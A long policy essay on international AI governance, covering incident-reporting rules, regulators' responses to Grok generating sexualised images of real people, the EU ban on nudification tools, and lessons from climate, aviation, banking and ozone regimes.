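The regulations gave WHO a reason to ask and an official to contact, and WHO received an incomplete reply four days after learning of the death. But Think Global Health points out that the regulations cannot hold a country accountable for withholding information. WHO also has fewer resources to press for answers because it cut its planned 2026–27 budget by a fifth as it prepared to lose American funding.

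Detection is a separate problem, because the reporting deadline starts only after officials have assessed an event. WHO aims for every country to be able to detect and understand new health threats within 24 hours by 2030 (WHO, 2026).

Gate 4 is modeled on DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance. A financial firm must check every month whether smaller incidents over the past six months had the same apparent root cause. If incidents that share a cause together meet the criteria for a major incident, the firm must treat them as one major incident. For example, three faults with the same apparent cause that each affect 40,000 customers would together pass the threshold of 100,000.

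DORA shows that lawmakers can write a grouping rule with measurable limits. It is not yet clear whether the rule catches problems that regulators would otherwise miss. The rule relies on each firm to group its own incidents, so if the same supplier caused one small fault at each of 20 banks, no single bank would see the pattern.

This difficulty is greater for AI. One provider can check whether its own model caused several incidents, but only an organisation with reports from many providers can see that different models are failing in the same way. The developer is unknown in more than a third of recent AI incidents, according to research that Gomez and colleagues cite.

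The proposed time limits may also be too short. The AI Incident Database adds most cases weeks or months after they happen, so a 30-day window could close before anyone notices the second incident. In the Russian influence campaign, investigators found some of the links only months or years later. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no way to reopen an expired window. Governments could fix this by measuring the window from the date investigators discover a link.

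### Who would receive the cases?

A country that wants to escalate an AI incident currently has no international body with a duty to receive the report and act on it. The OECD's voluntary form does not create such a duty. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reports that international organisations had called for international incident reporting but had not set it up by July 2025.

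Many national governments would not learn about the incidents either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined rules outside the leading AI powers. Of its 105 records on serious incident reporting, 27 are provisions that require or recommend some form of reporting, and the other 78 are confirmed absences of a rule. Australia and the United Kingdom each have more than 40 provisions on general-purpose AI but only two on reporting serious incidents.

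The Irkutsk case shows why an international body should not depend on governments alone for incident reports. Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine American industries and found that several sources can give a fuller picture. Most reports of collisions between aircraft and wildlife came from one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7%. An AI body could accept reports from hospitals, researchers and users as well as developers.

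Wei and Heim also warn against using one system both to learn from failures and to punish them, because people may not volunteer information that could lead to a fine. This supports separating the international body from the regulators that impose penalties. The mandatory reports at gate 3 would still need enforcement, which would probably have to come from national law.

Countries would also need to know in advance which of them lack the staff or technical skills to respond. Under the Health Regulations, 196 states report every year on 15 kinds of capacity, using 35 indicators. Gomez and colleagues suggest a similar assessment for AI, because nobody can gather this information in the first hours of an incident.

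Some coordination is possible without a worldwide body. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), a study of incidents with autonomous agents, found that the organisations involved coordinated poorly and had no shared standard. It recommends adopting a common definition of a reportable incident, preserving evidence and agreeing on terms for independent access to it. As a precedent, it describes how Israeli and Jordanian emergency responders developed a joint procedure and practised it in a simulated earthquake. A few governments and AI companies could do the same for the three events at gate 3, although their agreement would not cover a developer in a country that stayed out.

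## What happened when many countries faced the same incident?

In late 2025 and early 2026, people used the chatbot Grok to undress strangers in photographs. Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok, which is available on his social media platform X. A user could give Grok a picture of a real person and a short instruction, and Grok would post the altered image on X. *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports that the victims included private citizens, famous actresses, the First Lady of the United States and underage girls.

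The product and its fault were the same everywhere, so the case allows a natural comparison of how governments respond. It met the escalation gates for international coordination because it crossed borders, but each government acted under its own law.

### How many images did Grok make?

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit watchdog, estimated that Grok generated three million sexualised images of women and children in a matter of days, according to a January 2026 news report on LexisNexis. Over ten days, that would be about 12,500 images an hour.

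Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites another figure from the CCDH, at least 23,000 images that amount to child sexual abuse material. The legal definition of such material varies, and not every sexualised image is illegal. By mid-January, Australia's online safety regulator had reviewed some reported images for possible child exploitation and found that none met its legal threshold.

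Neither figure gives the number of victims in any one country, so the estimates cannot show where the harm was worst.

### Responses in January 2026

The table gives the main steps that Hendrix and Jahangir recorded up to 16 January, plus the formal EU investigation that followed.

| Jurisdiction | Steps | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| France | 2 January: Paris prosecutors confirm an investigation | Criminal law |
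| India | 3 January: IT ministry demands that X report on its corrective action | Information Technology Act and rules for online intermediaries |
| United Kingdom | 5 January: the media regulator, Ofcom, demands an explanation; 12 January: it opens a formal investigation | Online Safety Act |
| EU | 8 January: European Commission orders X to keep its documents on Grok; 26 January: it opens a formal investigation | Digital Services Act |
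| Indonesia | 10 January: government blocks Grok | Government order, citing pornography and human rights |
| Malaysia | 11 January: regulator restricts access to Grok; 13 January: authorities announce legal action | Communications and Multimedia Act |
| California | 14 January: governor asks the attorney general to investigate xAI | State attorney general's powers |
| Canada | 15 January: privacy commissioner extends an investigation of X to xAI | Privacy law |
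| Australia | By mid-January: regulator is investigating | Online safety law |
| United States (federal) | No official response from a regulatory agency by 16 January | None |

The same images broke different kinds of law. Canada's commissioner treated them as a use of personal data without consent. India's ministry told X to prevent "obscene, nude, indecent and sexually explicit content", and Malaysian law also prohibits obscene or indecent material. If the person in the picture has agreed to it, a rule based on consent allows the image, but a rule based on obscenity may still prohibit it.

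Governments also differed in how fast they could act. Indonesia blocked Grok a week after Reuters reported a flood of nearly nude images, and Malaysia followed a day later. Both called their blocks temporary, and Malaysia's regulator said its block would last until effective safeguards were in place. Canada's AI minister said the country was not considering a ban on X.

In the UK, Ofcom cannot block a service itself. It has to ask a court, and can do so only in the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). In *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom to a parliamentary committee, Griffiths (2026) acknowledged that this route is not particularly speedy and suggested a new power to order interim action in urgent cases. Some of the delay has a purpose, because a court can protect a lawful service from a hasty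 order.

Blocks also protect fewer people than they seem to. Indonesia's block made it harder for people in Indonesia to use Grok, but someone abroad could still make a fake nude of an Indonesian woman and post it. Ofcom noted when it opened its case that platforms can protect people in the UK without changing what users elsewhere see, according to NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*. That protects British viewers but doesn't help a British victim whose picture is circulating in other countries.

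### Was the platform or the user responsible?

Officials disagreed about who was responsible for the images, sometimes within the same government. Ireland's communications minister, Patrick O'Donovan, said users were responsible, not X, which the Irish Examiner described as a break with government colleagues. The UK prime minister told X to get a grip, and California's governor blamed xAI's own decisions.

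Malaysia pursued both users and companies. Its regulator said it would investigate X users who had broken the law, and the authorities later announced action against X and xAI for failing to protect people. In the United States, the Justice Department promised to prosecute anyone who produces or possesses AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This approach focuses first on users, although the department apparently did not mention Grok.

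There is a good case for blaming users for individual images, since each chose a victim, but their choices do not explain why one chatbot produced so many images. Police in dozens of countries would have had to trace thousands of people to achieve what a working safeguard could have done in one place.

On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The restriction applied to all users, including paying ones. X also said it had removed sexualised images of children and banned the users who made them, according to Politis' *'X' Rated*.

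### Did the restriction hold?

Ofcom called X's change a "welcome development" on 15 January but continued its investigation, as CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports.

The change did not solve the problem. In June, a WIRED investigation found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Some of these images could date from before the restriction, so their presence mainly shows poor removal. But guides to getting around the restriction were also public.

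A later report, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), cites Reuters for findings that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. The article does not make clear who ran these tests or when, and Ofcom's case page from the same day in October does not include the findings.

It is also hard to say who brought about the January restriction. By the time X announced it, regulators on several continents had contacted the company, two countries had blocked Grok, and three US senators had asked Apple and Google to enforce their terms of service. The pressure affected every country, so there is no unaffected country to use as a comparison. The sequence does suggest that governments can get a product changed worldwide without a worldwide rule, at least when many of them object at once.

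### Two investigations without a decision

The Online Safety Act soon limited the British case. On 3 February, Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation, as Digital Policy Alert records. The Act covers chatbots only if they let users interact with one another, search the internet or produce pornography, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Ofcom could therefore examine how X handled the images but not how xAI had built Grok.

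Ofcom's researchers then planned to test X and Grok in February and March, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. They also found that some accounts without age verification could still reach pornography on X, though this was not directly related to Grok. X fixed this, and on 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content.

At that point Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice, the step in which it sets out a suspected breach and lets the company respond. It planned another update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

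The EU case rests on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Articles 34 and 35 require X to assess and reduce the risks its services pose to society (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). The Commission is also examining whether X sent it a risk assessment before adding Grok's features (European Commission, 2026, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*). On 3 December, more than ten months after the case began, Vergnolle described it as still undecided.

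Enforcement against a foreign company can also become a dispute between governments. In September the US Justice Department moved to support X's court challenge to a separate EU fine of €120 million (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). That fine concerned X's blue checkmarks and other matters, but the Commission has reason to expect similar opposition if it penalises X over the Grok images.

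### The EU's ban on nudification tools

While the Commission investigated, EU lawmakers added a prohibition to the AI Act. It took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

The ban covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, sets out two situations in which a provider breaks it:

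- The provider intends the system to produce such material.
- The system's design makes such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The second is the relevant one for a general chatbot such as Grok. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

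The law therefore places duties on both sides of the dispute over responsibility, but it does not count people who use AI for personal purposes as deployers. If a student makes a fake nude of a classmate at home, the case probably falls under national criminal law.

The ban also leaves out many of the images that caused the outcry. The European Union limits it to pictures that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and its explanation of the law excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that show neither. An edit that puts an adult in a bikini seems to remain legal under the ban. X's voluntary restriction specifically covers bikinis, so it is stricter than the EU's ban on this point.

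Enforcement will probably be split too. The AI Office would supervise Grok, because xAI also developed the underlying model, while national regulators would deal with many smaller nudification sites. On those sites, the first few images are free, and a user needs only an email address and an ordinary portrait, according to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026).

Mantzarlis (2026) found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the biggest nudification sites were still online on the day the ban began. Millions of people in the EU still visit them. A site can stay within the law if it reliably obtains the consent of the person shown, but Mantzarlis reports that outsiders can't verify the sites' safeguards. The first day is too early to judge the ban.

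### What would a common floor have changed?

If every jurisdiction in the table had adopted the EU's ban as a minimum standard by autumn 2025, xAI would have had a duty to install safeguards before the first victim complained. British authorities could have acted against xAI directly, and a victim in Indonesia would have had some protection from users in other countries.

Countries would still have had plenty to decide for themselves. India and Malaysia could have kept their wider rules on obscenity. Each country could also have chosen when to block a service, how to prosecute users and what help to offer victims.

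The gain would have depended on the floor's wording and on whether companies obeyed it. A floor copied from the EU's ban would not have covered bikini edits of adults, and nobody has published how many of the three million images it would have covered. xAI might still have released Grok's image editing with weak safeguards. X already had to assess risks under the Digital Services Act, but Vergnolle found that it did not mention Grok as a risk in any of its three annual reports.

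A shared warning system might have helped sooner than a shared ban. Australia's regulator had received several reports of sexualised Grok images since late 2025, before the story made headlines in January. If it could have alerted other regulators through an agreed channel, they could have questioned X earlier. Regulators could also have shared their test results, so that Canada's privacy commissioner and the European Commission had access to Ofcom's.

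### Was existing law already enough?

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban and asks whether vigorous enforcement of existing rules would do more. Vergnolle reads the Digital Services Act as already requiring X to assess Grok, because the chatbot is either part of X's service or closely related to it. X's risk reports are good evidence for Vergnolle's view, since one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users.

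The speed of the first responses supports the same view. Within about two weeks, most governments in the table found a law they could use, and none had to wait for a treaty. If the Commission had checked earlier why Grok was missing from X's reports, it might have prevented some of the harm without new legislation.

The argument is weaker elsewhere. Better enforcement could not have brought xAI within Ofcom's jurisdiction. Canada's government was still promoting a bill to make it a crime to share intimate deepfakes without consent. The EU duties that Vergnolle relies on apply to very large platforms, so they do not cover a small nudification site. Some problems fall between poor law and poor enforcement. Griffiths points out that Ofcom struggles to collect fines from foreign sites with no assets in the UK, and more effort by Ofcom cannot solve that.

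The new ban therefore probably adds least for Grok on X, the case that made it famous, because Grok on X was already subject to strong EU duties that the Commission had yet to enforce. The ban adds more for standalone chatbots and small sites, if national regulators have the staff and powers to pursue them.

### Why one case cannot settle the design

Grok was unusually easy to fix from one place because Musk's companies controlled both the chatbot and the platform on which the images spread. Other tools can't be controlled from one place. The watchdog AI Forensics found that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face, the model-hosting platform, would undress a woman in response to a plain request (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). If people have downloaded such a model, its developer cannot install a safeguard in every copy. Under the EU's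 ban, the required corrections therefore depend partly on how the provider released the system.

The Grok images were also unusually visible because they appeared on a public platform, where journalists and regulators could see the fault. A biased credit-scoring system used in the same ten jurisdictions might have gone unnoticed for years, leaving governments with nothing to respond to.

Governments also agreed more readily than they would about most AI harms. Vergnolle notes that child sexual abuse material is the most clearly illegal kind of content. Even so, officials disagreed about who was responsible, and their laws defined the violation differently. They would probably find it harder to agree on a minimum standard for political deepfakes or emotionally manipulative chatbots.

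The case also cannot show which national response worked best. Indonesia's block and Canada's privacy investigation were followed by the same change to Grok, which X made for everyone. To compare the two approaches, researchers would need to know how many people were harmed in each country before and after, and the published estimates do not include these figures.

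## Where does the comparison with climate fail, and do other fields fit better?

Climate policy can help show countries how to start cooperating on AI, but it is a poor guide to how they should divide the rules between them. A strict rule in one large market can change an AI product everywhere, and AI changes too fast for a description of national differences to stay accurate. Aviation is a better model for faults in widely used products, as is the ozone treaty for narrow bans.

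### What AI policy can learn from climate policy

Governments often have to act before scientists agree on how large a danger is. Perlo (2025) notes in *After Paris* that countries held their first yearly climate conference in 1995, about six years before an extremely strong scientific consensus that humans were causing warming. Although experts disagree about the dangers of AI, Perlo wants governments to start drafting binding agreements so that a text is ready if severe risks become real.

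The climate record supports this only in part. The early start led to the Kyoto Protocol within two years, but it took 21 years of conferences to reach the Paris Agreement, whose emissions targets are not binding. Acting early can also lock in a bad design, which Cihon and colleagues think may be worse than having no central institution. Drafting a text carries less of this risk than signing one.

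Climate policy also shows the risk of free riding. The Paris Agreement requires countries to submit targets but does not require them to meet those targets. According to Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, some countries therefore promise little, and governments hesitate to criticise others for fear of drawing attention to their own failures. In AI, a country that lets its developers skip security tests gets new products sooner, while other countries share the risk.

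Another lesson is to agree on the facts first. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* recommends that AI policy copy the IPCC's scientific support for governments and keep updating its rules. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues also call a shared scientific understanding an important first step, but warn that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change. Governments have made progress towards this shared understanding. The UK launched the *International AI Safety Report* with 28 countries and the EU, and the UN General Assembly agreed in 2025 to create its own scientific panel.

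Finally, some countries have fewer resources than others. Harvard International Review reports that the UN has compared AI with climate change because the burden falls unevenly and poorer countries need help. Just as these countries need money for sea walls, they need money for experts who can examine medical software.

All four lessons support cooperation, but they give no reason to base local rules on differences between countries' incident records.

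### Can countries respond without affecting one another?

Local rules work best when one place's response doesn't change other places' exposure, as is usually the case with a city's heat plan. The same is true of some responses to AI. For example, if a French hospital has a radiologist check every X-ray, the risk to patients in Brazil doesn't change.

Rules about the product itself often fail the condition. The best-known example is the **Brussels effect**, a term that the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined for the EU's power to set standards for the rest of the world. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, describes two forms of it:

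- In the *de facto* form, companies apply EU rules to their products worldwide.
- In the *de jure* form, other governments copy EU law.

The EU's privacy law produced both. Apple and Google adopted its standards for their global markets, and it inspired laws in California and Brazil.

The *de facto* form depends on whether a company can afford to leave the EU and on what it costs to make a separate European version. Suppose the X-ray company earns €10 million a year in the EU, and a new EU rule requires a safer design. Changing the product everywhere would cost €3 million a year, and a separate European version would cost €4 million, so the company changes it everywhere and hospitals in Kenya get the safer design too. If the worldwide change cost €6 million instead, the company would make a European version, and Kenya would gain nothing. If the company earned only €2 million a year in the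 EU, it would leave that market.

### Evidence for a Brussels effect in AI

In a study of 2,973 companies, the Thomson Reuters Foundation found that 47% of those citing the AI Act in their governance disclosures are headquartered outside the EU (Hajdari, 2026, *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*). Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have also voluntarily aligned with parts of the EU's code of practice.

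The 47% is a share of a small group. Only 13% of the companies have a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those cite the Act. Multiplying the three shares gives about 3% of the sample, or 96 companies outside the EU.

Many of the 96 may also be legally required to follow the Act. Hajdari says they have no such obligation, but also explains that the Act applies to any organisation whose AI systems are used in the EU. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes voluntary adoption by companies from other legislatures copying EU law. To measure voluntary adoption, researchers would have to find companies that apply the Act to products they do not sell in Europe.

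Citing a law is also easier than changing a product. Only 12.4% of the companies in the sample have a policy requiring a human to review individual AI decisions.

In January 2026, X restricted Grok for all users, which is better evidence that pressure can change a product worldwide. But governments on several continents had objected, so the change was not specifically a Brussels effect.

### Evidence against it

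Few governments have copied the AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that the UK, Japan, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland had chosen lighter approaches, although Norway was adopting the Act. South Korea's AI law uses similar language about risk but does not require heavy inspections before release. Its highest fine is 30 million won, or about €21,000, whereas the EU can fine a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover.

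*Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) likewise finds the Brussels effect less apparent for AI than it was for online shopping and social media. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that some American companies have redesigned only their European services, but considers it too early to dismiss the effect.

Companies have also withheld AI products from the EU. In June 2026, Apple announced that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not come to iPhones and iPads there. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) blames the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law under which regulators would have required Apple to give rival assistants similar access to users' devices. Apple considered this unsafe and proposed introducing a protected form of access over 18 months.

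The European Commission replied that nothing in the law prevented the launch and that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption, according to *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026). *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Apple's chief executive and the Commission discussed the matter on 30 June. But in August the two sides were still giving different accounts, which Lefebvre (2026) compares in *Siri AI en Europe*.

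Whoever is right about the cause, the case shows that a company can vary an AI product's availability by both region and device. Apple planned to offer Siri AI in the EU on Macs but not on iPhones. Chen (2026) reports in *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* that people in China would also have to wait for it.

In 2024 Meta said it would not release a model that handles images and sound as well as text in the EU, because European regulation was unpredictable (Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model*). Under the licence terms in Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, companies and individuals based in the EU have no right to use the multimodal versions of Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 directly, but a company based elsewhere may build a product on them and sell it in the EU. European customers can therefore still be exposed to the models' faults even though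 European developers can't use them directly.

The evidence favours a limited Brussels effect. Paperwork and internal procedures seem to spread more easily than product features. Rules on how developers train and test a model may also spread, because training a second model for one region costs much more than switching off a feature there.

### When lax rules spread

Permissive rules can have wider effects than strict ones, because a strict country cannot recall a model that another country has let a developer publish. Meta acknowledges that it cannot see what people do with Llama after they download it, unless they send or publish the results. A licence that excludes Europeans therefore gives the EU little physical protection.

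Countries can safely set their own rules for how hospitals, banks and schools use AI. They have a stronger claim to be consulted on one another's rules for releasing models. A strict release rule may raise costs abroad or cause a company to withdraw a product, but a lax one can expose people in other countries to a danger that their own governments cannot remove.

Crum expects countries to influence one another through what political scientists call **experimentalist governance**. Each country tries its own approach, watches the results elsewhere and copies what works, with no central body setting the rules. Crum gives three reasons why this approach suits AI better than the Brussels effect does: AI's risks are unusually uncertain, companies may want regulation because it makes customers trust their products, and a few giants may not dominate the AI market as they do the internet.

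Crum's August 2025 article is a prediction, written before most of the AI Act applied, and the limited copying so far is consistent with it. But countries can learn from one another only if they publish comparable results, and such learning is too slow for a model that becomes dangerous the day someone releases it.

### Do differences between countries last long enough?

Gadea Rivas and Gonzalo had 70 yearly values for each temperature quantile. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so even perfect records of chatbot incidents would provide only about four yearly values. We can predict very little about the next ten years from a straight line through four points, especially when chatbots change several times a year.

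The use of AI also changes quickly. Americans' chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm are estimated to have tripled in a single year. Even specialists can miss what is about to become important. In a 2023 book on digital regulation, Bradford called AI a possible next frontier of the Brussels effect, but Crum notes that the book doesn't mention ChatGPT or any other large language model.

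Treaties are much slower. By Cihon and colleagues' count, the Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. On that timetable, a treaty begun when OpenAI was founded in December 2015 would be taking effect now.

National and regional laws have trouble keeping up too. The EU's strictest rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The law postponing most of them entered into force only six days earlier, on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

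Some relevant differences between countries do last. A country with few radiologists will probably still have few in five years, and courts, constitutions and languages change slowly. These differences are a better basis for local rules than a pattern in recent incidents. For example, a rule could require hospitals without a radiologist on duty at night to use a second check, whichever software they buy.

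Even durable differences may interact with AI only temporarily. If a model handles Bengali badly today, a warning to Bengali speakers is useful, but the next version may make it unnecessary. Cihon and colleagues suggest expiry dates, regular renegotiation and principle-based rules to keep institutions from becoming outdated. Climate policy also needs revision, but trends in average summer temperatures change more slowly than AI models do.

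### Few developers and billions of emitters

Nearly everyone contributes to greenhouse gas emissions by driving, heating a home or eating, but few organisations can train the most advanced AI models. The United States and China together produced almost 89% of the notable models of 2024 but account for roughly two-fifths of greenhouse gas emissions.

This makes common rules easier to apply, because inspectors could visit every leading developer, but it can also make them harder to agree on. Cihon and colleagues cite research showing that negotiations over new technology tend to be difficult when a few states have a much larger stake in it than others, or when companies know far more than governments. Both are true of AI. Countries without leading developers can ask for strict rules that would place little burden on them, while the two countries that would bear most of the burden could each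 block an agreement.

The small number may also be temporary, because falling costs and published models make the same capabilities available to more people. Common rules for leading developers would still give countries time to repair software flaws or improve their defences, because a capability usually appears first in the most expensive models.

### Harms that depend on law and values

A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in Spain has the same effect on the climate as one emitted in Japan, but whether an AI output is harmful can depend on where someone reads it.

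The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives examples of how far laws differ. China's rules for generative AI restrict content related to the "subversion of state power", so a chatbot's criticism of a government could be illegal there and protected speech elsewhere. The EU's AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces. If an employer in Madrid uses such software, Spain may record a violation of workers' rights, while a country without the ban may treat the same use as ordinary management.

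These differences make a common rule harder to write for speech, surveillance and discrimination. A broad definition of an incident would force countries to report things they consider lawful or even desirable, and a narrow one would leave out harms that other countries take seriously.

Differences in values matter much less for physical harm. Governments with different values can still agree to count deaths, injuries and stolen model weights. They could share a short list of these and keep longer national lists for everything else. Climate negotiators also disagree about values, such as how much weight to give future generations, but they can at least measure emissions in the same unit.

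### Rivalry over AI

States see AI as a source of military and economic power, which gives them less reason to accept limits. Many Americans fear that regulation would help Chinese companies catch up. Harvard International Review suggests that the United States and China may have less political will to regulate themselves on AI than on climate. Perlo considers the security rivalry over AI fiercer than the old dispute about whether China should count as a developing country in climate talks. Crum says China's interest in cooperating on rules seems to have fallen after the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese model.

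Rivalry between countries makes most shared rules harder to agree on and to verify, and this is the most serious weakness in the comparison with climate. A government can estimate another country's emissions from its fuel use, but it would need access to some of a rival's most valuable secrets to check how well that rival protects its model weights.

Rivals have still cooperated on dangerous technology when they saw a shared interest. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear policy. According to one of them, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal for international control of nuclear technology, as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted fewer countries to have the bomb.

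By this reasoning, the best candidates for common rules are measures that each side wants the other to take even if it gains no advantage itself. The United States and China each have reason to want the other to keep its most dangerous models from criminals. They share much less interest in slowing their own most useful products.

### Would aviation, banking or ozone policy be a better model?

Critics often reject a comparison because the two fields are too different. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the fields aren't closely similar, since we also learn something from understanding why a policy that succeeded elsewhere would fail for AI. The table compares three fields that combine common and national rules.

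| | Aviation | Bank supervision | Ozone protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common part | Safety standards and a procedure for investigating accidents | Minimum levels of capital | Schedules for phasing out harmful chemicals, with later dates for poorer countries |
| National part | Certifying aircraft; licensing pilots and airlines | Daily supervision and any stricter requirements | How to meet the schedule |
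| Who enforces | National authorities, some of which restrict airlines from countries with poor oversight | National supervisors | National governments, backed by limits on trade with outsiders |
| Result | Flying is far safer than in the 1970s | Banks hold more capital than before 2008, but some still fail suddenly | Countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals |

None of the three makes a country's standard stricter because that country has recorded more harm. The ozone treaty gave developing countries extra time to comply if they used little of the ozone-depleting chemicals per person. It did not set stricter requirements for Australia or Chile, where thinner ozone exposes people to more ultraviolet light.

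The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets standards under a 1944 treaty. A country that departs from a standard must notify ICAO. The agency can audit a country's safety oversight but cannot ground an aircraft. The strongest pressure comes from large markets such as the United States and the EU, which can restrict airlines from countries whose oversight they consider inadequate.

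After an aircraft accident, the country where it happened leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built may take part, as may the operator's home country. Investigators look for causes, not for someone to punish.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how well aviation's approach fits a shared software fault. The same flight-control software pushed the aircraft's nose down before two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, that killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft a day after the second crash, and the United States did so two days later. European regulators then did their own review before letting it fly again.

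The case also shows the danger of relying on one authority. Other countries had accepted the American certification, and American regulators had delegated much of the work to Boeing. If the X-ray company's home regulator made a similar mistake, hospitals in all six countries could install the faulty update. A common test therefore needs some independent checking.

Aviation is a weaker comparison where AI harm is hard to see or a product changes every week. A crash is obvious, and an aircraft's design may stay in use for decades. A credit-scoring model may treat people unfairly without anyone noticing, and the version responsible may be gone by the time investigators arrive. An aviation-style system for AI would need providers to keep old versions and records of their use.

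The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, agreed in 1988 that international banks should have capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. Capital is a bank's own money, which can absorb losses. The committee's standards have no legal force until countries adopt them, and a country can demand more.

A floor of this kind could suit AI security. But many banks that needed rescue in 2008 had met the minimum shortly before, partly because the rules rated some dangerous assets as safe. Countries then raised the requirements, and Credit Suisse still collapsed in 2023 with more capital than the minimum. A floor for AI could give false reassurance more easily than one for bank capital, which is fairly measurable, because nobody has a figure like 8% for the safety of a model. AI developers could also learn to pass a fixed test without making their models safer.

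The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set binding schedules for reducing chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Richer countries paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch to alternatives, and members limited trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Every UN member eventually joined. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

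Scientists can detect violations of the treaty from a distance. In 2018 they found an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned gas and later traced much of it to eastern China, after which emissions fell.

General-purpose AI is a harder case because experts disagree about its dangers and no substitute offers the same benefits without the risks. Air sampling also can't detect a stolen model, as it can emissions. A ban on a narrow product is more promising. For example, tools for making fake nude images of real people have little legitimate value, and lawful users can turn to ordinary image editors.

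Even a successful ban can cause harm elsewhere. Cihon and colleagues describe how the Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases. Governments did not agree to reduce HFCs until 2016. A ban on one kind of AI tool could likewise push its users towards downloadable models that are harder to supervise.

### One institution or several?

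Each of these models suits only part of AI policy. Carnegie Endowment expects the result to be a **regime complex**, a set of overlapping institutions with no single one in charge. It divides their work into four tasks:

- assessing the science;
- setting standards;
- sharing AI's benefits;
- protecting international security.

Climate policy already works this way, with a treaty system, a scientific panel, development banks and several funds.

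With several institutions, different groups of countries can handle different problems. Nearly all countries could take part in a scientific assessment, while a few with advanced AI developers could agree on security. These institutions can also make progress without waiting for a treaty. But they may duplicate work or leave gaps, and a dissatisfied government can look for a forum that suits it better or create its own. The Carnegie Endowment treats cyberspace as a warning, because disagreement among the major powers has left its governance extremely fragmented.

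Cihon and colleagues see advantages in a central body. It can have more authority over governments, as the World Trade Organization (WTO) does. Environmental negotiators have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. Governments also need fewer staff to deal with one organisation. A small country may have only two or three AI specialists, who cannot attend the meetings of ten bodies.

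The main drawback of a central body is that it is slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, and if it fails, every task it handles may suffer at once.

Another difficulty is getting countries to join, because strict rules tend to put them off and weak rules achieve less. The Council of Europe's AI convention is legally binding and open to countries outside Europe, but Harvard International Review reports that it has already drawn criticism for its exceptions for private companies and military activities. Cihon and colleagues suggest that if separate agreements each covered a narrow subject, powerful states might accept at least some of them.

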